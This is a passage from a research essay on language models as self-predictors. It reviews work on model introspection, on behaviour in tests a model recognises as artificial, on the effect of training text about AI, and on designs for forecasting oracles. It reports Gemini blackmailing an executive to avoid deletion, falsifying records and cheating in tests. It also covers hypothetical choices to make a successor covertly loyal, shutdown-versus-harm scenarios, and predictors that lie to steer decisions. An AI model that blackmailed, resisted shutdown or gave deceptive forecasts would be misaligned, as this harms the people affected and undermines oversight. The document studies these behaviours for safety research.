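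"I will be hydrated" is also self-fulfilling, so the first definition would count it as an action too. The author deals with this in an appendix by following the path from the predictor's beliefs to its actuator (here, the arm) and on to the world. The actions are the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that carries everything the predictor has learned about its actuator. Once that set contains "I grab the glass", the belief about hydration adds nothing, so it isn't counted as an action.

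A harder problem is that the definition of a goal can't distinguish an aim from a side effect that the agent foresees. Suppose the glass is wet and will leave a ring on the table. "There will be a ring on the table" is probable and depends on the drinker's action, so it qualifies as a goal, even though the drinker would happily use a coaster.

If a newspaper corrects its forecasts each week, the definition also makes its goal depend on its first forecast. Deriving preferences from the fixed points an agent moves to had the same problem. Nothing makes such a newspaper look for another way to cause a run, whereas a drinker with an empty glass goes to the tap.

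The paper acknowledges that its definition leaves out goals the agent doesn't yet expect to reach. Olympic athletes, for example, probably did not expect a medal as children. It proposes treating a long-term goal as a bias towards a belief, strong enough that other beliefs change to fit it. Suppose a young swimmer believes both "I will win a medal" and "I will sleep late tomorrow". An unbiased predictor would become less confident about the medal. A predictor biased towards the medal would instead drop the belief about sleeping late, and because beliefs about getting up are self-fulfilling, the swimmer would get up.

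This unfinished part of the account is more promising than the finished part. If the local pool closed, the same bias would lead the swimmer to expect to train elsewhere, and therefore to do so, as a preference would. But a swimmer could also protect the belief by ignoring bad lap times, which would be a delusion. A full definition would have to require that the bias works through actions and explain where the bias comes from.

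The author also notes that there is no full mathematical model of a self-predictor. If the system consists of many smaller predictors, it is unclear whether they can predict one another, or how to resolve the circularity that results. Logical induction, which combines the bets of many simulated traders, might supply a model in which the richest traders represent biases, but the author concedes that traders don't yet give a satisfying account of biases. A self-predictor with enough computing power might also become consistent enough to approximate a utility maximizer, which would reduce the contrast between the two.

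One reader suggested that limited computing power matters more than the essay allowed. Modelling oneself modelling others takes computation away from planning, so some inconsistency with oneself is usually best. The reader thought a slowly changing identity might help stabilise the remaining self-modelling.

### Whether models know what they will do

The essay assumes that capable models learn to anticipate their own actions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues tested a similar idea. They *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the record of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it had *privileged access*, or information about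 itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can judge their own temperature setting. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which it had been. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence alone. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models. The test is demanding because the software applies the temperature after the network has produced its probabilities.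 The network therefore has to infer the setting from how odd the words are, which other models can also do.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found further evidence for privileged access. The paper tested whether an explanation of a model's answer helps a separate model predict the first one's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer, also had it.

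A model can also predict itself well without observing itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or built-in biases, so each would predict the other poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to their access to the abstractions they have learned. It does not take the results as evidence that a model monitors its own processing.

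A model's correct reports about itself may also come from memory. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights. Ordinary models could not guess these weights from common sense, and their reports correlated with the true values at only 0.10 and −0.01. But a fine-tuned model that reports its weights correctly may be retrieving a fact about itself that the fine-tuning stored.

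Most of these experiments test the first premise of the argument, that the predictor's model of the world includes its own output, but they do not test forecasts that make themselves true. When a model answers a hypothetical question in one conversation and acts in another, the answer cannot affect the action, so the response function is flat and only one self-prediction is accurate. If the model wrote "I will refuse" and then refused in the same conversation, it might have known what it would do, or it might only have continued a text that contained those words. A record of accurate forecasts could not distinguish between these two explanations.

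### Gemini in tests that it recognised as artificial

The essay's main evidence comes from *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often misbehaved in tests even when its written reasoning described them as artificial. This finding challenges the common assumption among researchers that a model behaves better if it recognises a test.

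The team used three settings. The first is a set of 40 tasks in which following the instructions conflicts with doing the right thing. In one task, the instructions are to make a clinic's patient records 100 per cent complete before an audit, and the model then discovers that some of the data are missing. The team ran two versions of each task five times each, for 400 runs in total.

In the second setting, the model has 15 queries to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. The hints "higher" and "lower" are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Fifteen such hints carry less than 2 bits of information in total, and identifying the number takes 10 bits, so an honest player will usually fail. The model is told not to cheat, but it can open the file that contains the number. The team ran this 60 times. In half the runs, the model was also told that giving up was fine, which reduced cheating only somewhat.

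In the third setting, with 100 runs, the model plays a company's AI system. The model learns from emails that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. Other details of the story leave blackmail as the only way to prevent the deletion.

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each run was ethical and whether the tested Gemini model's reasoning clearly treated the situation as contrived. The tested model behaved unethically only slightly less often in runs where its reasoning did so. The kind of contrivance it described mattered more.

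| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to provoke a violation | Gemini avoided them |
| A safety evaluation | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the team ran for comparison, reliably refused to act unethically in all three settings.

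The essay's author reads from the data that Gemini behaved unethically about 25 per cent of the time when it believed it was under evaluation. The author argues that a utility maximizer would not act this way, because it would have a stable preference between deletion and blackmail, whatever it thought the setting was. A predictor would continue the story that fits best. In one run Gemini drafted the blackmail email, described the prompt as a clear AI safety sandbox, judged that the draft fitted the scenario perfectly, and sent it.

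But a stable preference for pleasing whoever designed the task could produce most of this pattern. A system with that preference would refuse in a safety evaluation and break the rules in a puzzle, because it would believe the designers wanted different things. Training that rewards a model for satisfying graders could easily create such a preference. This explanation fits less well with Gemini's misconduct in tests it recognised as safety evaluations. Google DeepMind describes some of those runs as mixed or confused. In one, Gemini called the task a classic AI ethics test, then falsified the data while praising an "incredibly clever puzzle".

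The prediction account also risks fitting any outcome, since whether the model blackmails the executive or refuses, its choice can be called the coherent ending. Testing the account requires a measure of coherence that doesn't depend on what the model finally did. One could measure how likely the base model, before any training on rewards, finds each ending. If the finished model's choices followed those probabilities across scenarios, the prediction account would gain support. If they followed the designer's apparent wishes even where the base model predicted something else, the preference for pleasing would be the better explanation.

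Google DeepMind does not claim to have direct evidence that Gemini's interpretation of a scenario caused its behaviour. The written reasoning might be a rationalisation, although the team sees little reason for Gemini to rationalise, because these tests score only what a model does. The judge model came from the same family as the model being tested, but GPT-5.4 gave similar results on a sample, and people reviewed many of the classifications. Gemini seldom described a scenario as a trap or a simulation, so there is less evidence for those two rows of the table.

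Training history might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro treated so many scenes as puzzles. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro often mistook real situations for tests. It could also recite the identifying string in the files of BIG-bench, a large benchmark. According to the post, Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. If most of the contrived scenes in a model's training data were puzzles, it might well treat a new one as a puzzle too. This is a conjecture about Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an experimenter could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without the benchmarks.

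### Changing the stated identity

The author also cites *The Artificial Self* (2026), which tested how changing a model's assigned identity affects its behaviour. In the experiment, as *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes it, an AI assistant working inside a company has a goal and must either take a harmful action or accept a shutdown, which would end its chance of helping with the goal. The experimenters varied both the goal and the identity given in the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Changing the identity shifted the outcomes about as much as changing the goal. The author concludes that identity and goals are hard to separate, because a model that predicts its own actions from a description of itself will act differently under a different description.

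There are two other possible explanations. The identity is part of the instructions, so a model that follows instructions would respond to it even if it didn't predict its own behaviour. An identity can also change how much an assistant would lose in a shutdown. An assistant that identifies with its current session loses everything when the session ends, while one that identifies with the network's stored settings loses almost nothing. A system with fixed preferences and a wish to continue would therefore choose differently depending on which identity it was given.

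*The Artificial Self* also tested how stable identities are. A model received one identity in its system prompt, read several alternatives and rated how much it would like to switch to each. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* adapted this procedure to identities that contradict themselves. Some of these were also stable, though less so in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

These results fit poorly with the idea that models settle on the most coherent world, since a consistent self should then replace a contradictory one. It seems more likely that the question has many self-consistent answers and that the model stays near the starting point the prompt gives it. However, the ratings measure only what a model writes about switching, and its behaviour might be less stable.

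GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or a tool, while earlier GPT models and other model families preferred richer identities. The essay's author suspects that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5.2 to play down a self-model it still has, and thinks this may be a warning sign of hidden goals. A simpler explanation is that training taught GPT-5.2 what to write when asked what it is. The ratings can't show whether it also has a hidden self-model.

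### A character that the training text left undefined

A system prompt can set an identity for one conversation. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) asked where the default identity came from. Developers wanted a network to predict the lines of a helpful AI assistant when its training text contained no such assistant. *Jan's Shortform* summarises the result as a character only lightly constrained by the system message and the training for helpfulness. More of the character emerged as text about AI assistants entered the training data of later models.

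A base model continuing a letter by a nineteenth-century doctor can use what it has learned about such people, and it can be wrong about them. The first assistant had no real counterpart, so a model predicting its words had nothing to be wrong about. In a comment, nostalgebraist argued that developers make this problem worse by having the assistant describe itself as a next-word predictor. The description is circular, because the assistant would say whatever the network predicts, and the network should predict whatever the assistant would say. Taken alone, it leaves the assistant's whole character undetermined, just as an unconstrained question leaves a single word undetermined.

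According to nostalgebraist, developers chose some of the character's main traits early on, perhaps without much thought, and the models supplied others when they had to predict details that nobody had specified. The proposed remedy is for developers to deliberately write a full character, one that knows it is an AI and that people designed it. Another commenter thought that the detailed specifications some companies now write already leave less of the character undefined.

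Richard Ngo, who mentored the self-predictor essay's author, replied that people work in a similar way. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness requires, and then fill in the meaning over the years. Ngo concluded that vague, self-fulfilling identities are normal for minds in general, but he still thought developers should worry about models learning the wrong identities.

If text about AI fills in the character, stories about dangerous AI might help make it dangerous. Hubinger agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted this part. His toy model has only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misbehaving AI in the training text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds, but later training shifts it far more. For example, if the text quadrupled the odds of the bad character (2 bits)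 and later training then favoured the good one by 20 bits, about a million to one, the text would hardly matter.

A reply under nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many different characters, including some deceptive ones, would avoid bad outputs during training. If the two characters give the same answers to every training question, later training contributes 0 bits in favour of either, however long it lasts, and the factor of four from the earlier text is unchanged. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, warned that real training may not weigh characters in the Bayesian way that this kind of calculation assumes.

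A commenter, janus, worried more about feedback loops than about any particular text, because earlier models' writing deeply influences the models that learn from it. Pretraining has a flat response function for a single model, but not for a series of models. In an extreme case, each new model would learn only from the previous model's answers to a yes-or-no question, sampled at a temperature of 1/2. If the first model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.60, its successors would give it 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96. If the first model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.40, its successors would move towards "No" just as quickly. Plenty of human text in the training data would slow this down. At a temperature of 1, the probability would drift only by chance, as in Pólya's urn.

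### Training text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI changes how language models behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data without most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

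The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One question is about how to design a successor. The good action gives the successor the goals its developers specified, and the bad one secretly makes it loyal to the current model's values. The researchers had included situations from 2,671 of the questions in the invented documents and left out the other 1,503.

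| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The questions were hypothetical, so no choice had any consequences. The results show that text about what AI systems do can change what a model does when it plays an AI system. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones also affected answers to the other questions. Each result is an average over eight prompt formats, including both orders of the answers, so a bias toward the first option can't explain it. But the researchers did not vary what the actions would lead to, so a prior about how AI assistants behave would explain the results as well as a preference would.

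On Hubinger's scale, the drop from 45 to 9 per cent is about 3 bits. The rise from 31 to 45 per cent, which ordinary discussion of AI accounts for, is slightly less than 1 bit. These are shifts in the odds of single choices, so they are only roughly comparable to his weights for whole characters, but his guess about the size of the effect looks reasonable.

Contrary to his prediction, later training did not overwhelm the effect here. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training as chat assistants, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary data still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read about well-behaved AI, a gap of more than 2 bits in log odds. The gap probably remained because the safety examples in the further training mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests, and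 rarely covered deception or seeking power.

After the further training, though, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in later training. The models are also small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and they left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use.

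### Two motives that fit the same examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as a dispatcher who decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. The dispatcher could choose the ship that makes the most profit or the one that a fictional charter of seven rules requires. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same ship, so the examples don't show which motive the dispatcher has.

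The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflict. Models trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on text about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Both groups had seen the same examples of the task, so the earlier text determined which motive they acted on. This is the clearest evidence that training history can work as a selection rule when later data fit more than one answer.

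It also shows that a small number of contrary examples can override that history. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and profit-seeking in the other group fell from 92 to 46 per cent. The first change is about 6 bits, twice the largest effect in the study by Tice and colleagues. Hubinger was therefore right about later training that bears on the question, though his critics were right about other later training.

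*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier result by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from previous fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is much more robust. This may be compatible with the finding by Baines and colleagues, because they added their documents to models that had already been pretrained.

Varying the price of the ship that the charter required gave a further clue to why the models chose it. Models that had seen only ambiguous examples kept choosing it as it became more expensive. After seeing the 2 per cent of conflicting examples, they chose it less often as the price rose. A system that weighs outcomes would normally respond to price, so the models that had seen only ambiguous examples look more like they were following a rule. But the rule led to a different ship in each case, so they had learned more than a habit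 of giving one answer.

In ordinary conversation, the models with and without the conflicting examples endorsed the charter about equally often, although one group mostly followed it and the other mostly did not. Asking the models what they value would not have revealed this difference in behaviour, and a model's ratings of possible identities could be misleading for the same reason.

The training method also mattered. Baines and colleagues taught the task to another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, by rewarding good choices instead of showing it examples. The cases were still ambiguous, so following the charter and seeking profit earned the same reward. When the models answered without written reasoning, they came to favour profit by a small majority whatever they had read earlier, and reading about the charter raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points. Finding the cheapest ship takes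 one comparison, while following the charter means applying seven rules, so a bias towards simple policies may explain the preference for profit. With written reasoning, a model that had read the charter sometimes quoted it word for word, used it to narrow down the options, and then chose the more profitable ship.

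## Designs that leave the predictor nothing to choose

When the dispatcher's training examples fitted two motives, earlier text determined which one the models acted on. Designers who don't want to depend on a predictor's history can change its question so that only one answer is self-consistent, or let something other than the predictor pick the answer. A stop-gradient does neither, because it leads towards an accurate answer without determining which one. Leaving only one accurate answer is not enough if the predictor searches for the best score, because it may choose an inaccurate answer that makes the outcome more predictable.

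### Answers that nobody reads

The most direct approach is to flatten the response function, so that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome used to score it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. On a small random share of questions, the software hides the answer (an *erasure*), waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. On all other questions, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer.

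Let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, and let S be the oracle's score under a proper scoring rule. The reward is I × S, so the oracle does best by reporting how likely the event is *given an erasure*. Nobody can react to an erased answer, so this probability doesn't depend on what the oracle writes. For example, if the chance of a bank run is 0.4 in a week without a forecast, the only correct answer is 0.4.

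The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the right forecast is 6 if it is erased before anyone reads it, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would come true is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

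Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks knows they will read the answer. This objection is fair for a bank forecast but matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. In that paper's version, erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so operators don't have to hide real answers.

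Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can only give answers from a short approved list. An oracle restricted to "run" and "no run" can still make either answer true. They warn against asking such an oracle questions where naming an unlikely answer makes that answer likely.

### Blindness to consequences

A counterfactual oracle predicts a world that its answer doesn't affect, but it might still choose the answer for its effects on the real world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, compares this to someone whose friends ask who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress the friends. A *consequence-blind* oracle ignores every link between its answer and the world when choosing it. Rubi and Johannes argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary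 one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, whatever it answers, so only one answer counts as correct. But it is unclear how to train such an oracle, because recorded data can't distinguish it from one that would use its influence.

They do see some reason to expect that training will at least produce honest reporting. Suppose forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3 for an event would each be accurate if reported. Their expected log losses are about 0.50 and 0.61, so an oracle that maximizes its score would report 0.8. An oracle that reports its estimate of the probability would have no basis for choosing between them. Both kinds have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximizer also has to work out which report would score best, and this extra step doesn't improve its score on recorded data. A bias towards simplicity might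 therefore favour the honest reporter. This is plausible, but the honest reporter would still need some other way to break the tie.

### A fixed prior in the predictor's place

A consequence-blind oracle can still face self-reference. Like Maxwell's dualist predictor, it may simulate itself without recognising itself, enter a regress, and end up at a fixed point that nobody selected. Rubi and Johannes suggest preventing this by replacing the predictor, wherever it appears in its own model, with a fixed prior over its outputs or with a simpler oracle.

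In the bank example, let the prior be that the newspaper will print 0.4. The predictor works out how depositors would respond to that number:

f(0.4) = 3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³ = 0.352.

The predictor answers 0.352 and stops. The calculation has only one result, so it has nothing to choose. But the forecast is inaccurate, because once the newspaper prints 0.352, the chance of a run falls to about 0.28.

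The choice of answer now depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.6, the predictor answers 0.648, and the chance of a run rises to about 0.72. On an unconstrained question, the answer is the prior.

This is still an improvement, because people can write the prior down, inspect it and keep it the same for every question. Rubi and Johannes warn that the replacement would be risky if the predictor could influence which prior its designers used. Engineers would also lose the benefit if they kept updating the prior to match the newspaper's latest forecast. The forecasts would then start at 0.4 and follow the newspaper's weekly corrections down to 0.

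### Oracles that read each other

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own forecast, but it accounts for people reading the other oracle's forecast.

The same can happen with two newspapers covering the bank. If their oracles forecast a and b, the first is correct by its own standard when a = f(b), and the second when b = f(a). Both conditions hold only when a and b are both 0, both 1/2 or both 1. These are the same three fixed points as before, even though each oracle ignores its own influence.

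Rubi and Johannes write that only fixed points can be stable in this situation. This is true for the depositors, whose response rises with the forecast, but not for the drivers who avoid a road in proportion to the forecast chance of a jam. For the drivers, f(p) = 1 − p, so the two oracles can give any pair of forecasts that adds up to 1, such as 0.3 and 0.7. A single public forecast would have only one accurate value, 1/2, so adding a second oracle creates a choice.

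A single company can cause the same problem by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words, because they want to know the answer.

Telling the oracle to imagine that it doesn't exist may not help, because people in that world would have a reason to build another oracle. The oracle could imagine a world where oracles can't be built, but nobody knows how to get training data from such a world, and forecasts about it might not apply to ours. One commenter suggested imagining a law of nature that prevents anyone from reading an oracle's predictions. That world would be more like the real one, and nobody in it would gain anything by building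 a second oracle.

### Keeping self-predictions open

Another proposal is for the predictor to commit as little as possible on questions about itself. *One path to coherence conditionalization* describes an ideal predictor that only narrows down the possibilities based on its input. If the input leaves several answers open, the predictor has no preference among them. The post says the predictor's output should be "minimally collapsed", meaning roughly that it rules out no more than the input does.

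A commenter thought this sounded like the principle of *maximum entropy*, under which a reasoner adopts the most spread-out probabilities that fit what it knows. The reasoner would give each answer to an unconstrained yes-or-no question a probability of 1/2. It would also choose 1/2 from the three accurate forecasts for the bank.

The post's author doubted that maximum entropy was enough, because a predictor with the information that a question is about itself can still use its expectations about its own output to narrow the answer. For example, if it already assigns a probability of 1 to saying "yes", the most spread-out probabilities consistent with that expectation still give "yes" a probability of 1.

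The author proposed that the predictor treat the machine that will answer as unknown and average over all the predictors that might be in its place. Its output could then favor one answer only if possible predictors in general did. Suppose nine in ten of them would print "no run" and one in ten "certain run". The average chance of a run is 0.1, so the predictor prints 0.1. This is another version of the fixed prior, and somebody still has to decide which predictors are possible and how likely each one is. The author also worried that many possible predictors might cooperate without communicating and so favor the same answer, and recommended constraining self-predictions by a more explicit method.

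Even if the method worked, the software would still draw one word, which would settle the outcome. If the newspaper forecast a 1/2 chance of a run at every bank, about half the banks would have runs.

### Ending a chain of forecasts in a real outcome

Training can also create self-reference if operators reward a predictor for agreeing with its own later forecasts. In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun proposes doing this deliberately with models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. If operators ask such a model in August about an election in November, it may write whatever would impress a grader immediately. Instead, operators would ask it in August what it will forecast in September, in September what it will forecast in October, and in October who will win. They would score the August and September forecasts each against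 the next one, and the October forecast against the election result.

If the chain had no end, the model could choose any number and repeat it every month, and each forecast would accurately predict the next. The chain ends with the election result, which removes this freedom. If a candidate has a 0.7 chance of winning, the best October forecast is 0.7. Leaving aside any news that arrives in between, the best September and August forecasts are also 0.7. Arun calls the final comparison with the election result essential for this reason.

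A bias shared by every instance of the model can grow along the chain. Suppose each instance likes to give optimistic forecasts and knows that the others do too. Arun represents this as a bonus proportional to the forecast. Under squared error, an instance that expects the next forecast to be r chooses p to maximize

−(p − r)² + bp,

where b is the strength of the bias. The best choice is p = r + b/2. With b = 0.04, each step adds two percentage points, so the forecasts are 0.72 in October, 0.74 in September and 0.76 in August. Arun notes that the bias compounds linearly under squared error but exponentially under log loss. Under log loss, each step multiplies a small probability by roughly the same factor. With b = 0.1, a 1 per cent chance grows to about 3.4 per cent after twelve steps.

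Training can correct this because every step produces a visible error. In the squared-error example, the August forecast is two points higher than the September forecast it was supposed to match. Some errors don't compound. If the model has too little information about the election, this affects the October forecast once, however long the chain is.

The real outcome determines the forecasts only if it doesn't depend on them. If depositors read the last forecast in a chain about a bank run, any of 0, 1/2 or 1 could be accurate for that forecast, and the earlier ones will match it. Arun accepts this limit and gives an example in which AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stick to cautious schedules. The model forecasts that most will speed up, so each company does too, to avoid falling behind.

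The method also requires that the model believe the operators will score it this way, and that the operators keep control of the final reward. If the model expected another AI system to take over the rewards before the election, it might forecast whatever that system would reward.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig keeps self-fulfilling answers but has the oracle report a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. Readers may act on any narrower part of the range or ignore the answer, and the resulting probability must still lie within the range. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets this requirement.

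Heitzig proves that, for a single event, this range runs from the *baseline*, the chance of the event when the oracle gives no answer, to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. The proof assumes that f is continuous and never falls, and that any reaction to an announced range is one that some single value in the range would also provoke. For a bank run, the oracle would report a range of 0 to 0.4 if the baseline were 0.4, and 0.6 to 1 if it were 0.6.

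The oracle has nothing to choose, but its report now depends heavily on the baseline, as it did on the fixed prior. A baseline of 0.4 also leaves out the accurate forecast of 1. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every fixed point, but for the bank that is the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives depositors no information. On an unconstrained question, the narrow version gives only the baseline, and the wide version again gives the whole range. A language model could report either, but the software would still have to print one word.

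### Letting people choose from the list

Operators could instead let people choose among the accurate answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without pursuing goals, but warns that even a purely predictive system could in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work between two parts of the system.

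The predictor answers hypothetical questions such as "If the newspaper printed 0.2, how likely would a run be?" Each question fixes the printed number in advance, so it has one correct answer, in this case f(0.2), or about 0.10. A separate program, called the *scaffold*, can then look for printed numbers that equal the predictor's answers. In the bank example, it would find 0, 1/2 and 1, and choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can pick the number with the smallest error. In the Covid example, that is 1/2, which is still off by 1/2.

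This design keeps all the accurate answers but lets people see the rule that selects among them. If people tell the scaffold to print the accurate forecast with the fewest bank runs, it follows the same rule as FixDT, using a utility function they supplied. The system as a whole is then making a decision about the bank. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build an agent around their predictor, and claim only that the predictor itself has no stake in the outcome.

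People then have to say which outcomes are better, and Rubi and Johannes wanted oracles partly to avoid that problem. Judging outcomes is easy for a bank run but harder for something like share prices, where a rise helps some people and hurts others.

The list also depends on the predictor's answers about numbers that the newspaper never prints. As Heitzig points out, only the forecast the oracle actually gives can be checked against an outcome, so it is unclear how the system should learn about the others. Bengio and colleagues rely on training that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. If developers rewarded it for accuracy after release, it could earn more reward by giving false answers about options that nobody would then try.

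### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, shows how such a lie can improve a predictor's score. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent gets the best score, so they don't get the extra care.

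The hospital could instead ask for the risk under each option and choose the option with the lower risk, but this lets the predictor influence the choice. If the predictor answers honestly, the patients get extra care and its expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds the care and never tests that claim. The predictor is then scored only on its honest forecast of 90 per cent without extra care, which has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

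Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. If both give the same false forecast, they tie at zero, just as they would if both forecasts were true, so they gain nothing by steering the hospital towards the more predictable outcome. But either can gain by giving a true forecast instead. Suppose one correctly forecasts a 20 per cent risk with extra care, and the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast it receives. That predictor's expected error is 0.16. Its rival's forecast is off by 0.75, which gives an expected error of 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225, so the accurate predictor gets the higher score.

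Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, this method leads the decision maker to the best option in every equilibrium. No other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honesty in this way. The incentive to be honest is weaker for options the decision maker is certain not to take, but choosing at random among acceptable options can extend the full incentive to all of them.

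Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first, then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained with joint scoring became more accurate, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Joint scoring also reduced steering that networks had already learned. Hudson cautions that the simulation is a toy and that the theorems don't yet cover predictors with different information.

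Competition alone would not determine what newspapers print about the bank. If two newspapers compete and depositors respond to the average of their forecasts, both can print 0 or both can print 1, and in either case neither can beat the other by changing only its own forecast.

But an editor could combine joint scoring with a choice from a list. The editor would treat each number the newspaper might print as a separate action, and privately ask two competing predictors how likely a run would be after each. Depositors would see only the printed number, so the private forecasts could affect the bank only through the editor's choice. Neither predictor would gain by influencing that choice. The editor could then print "no run" because it was better for the depositors, knowing that "certain run" would have been just as accurate.
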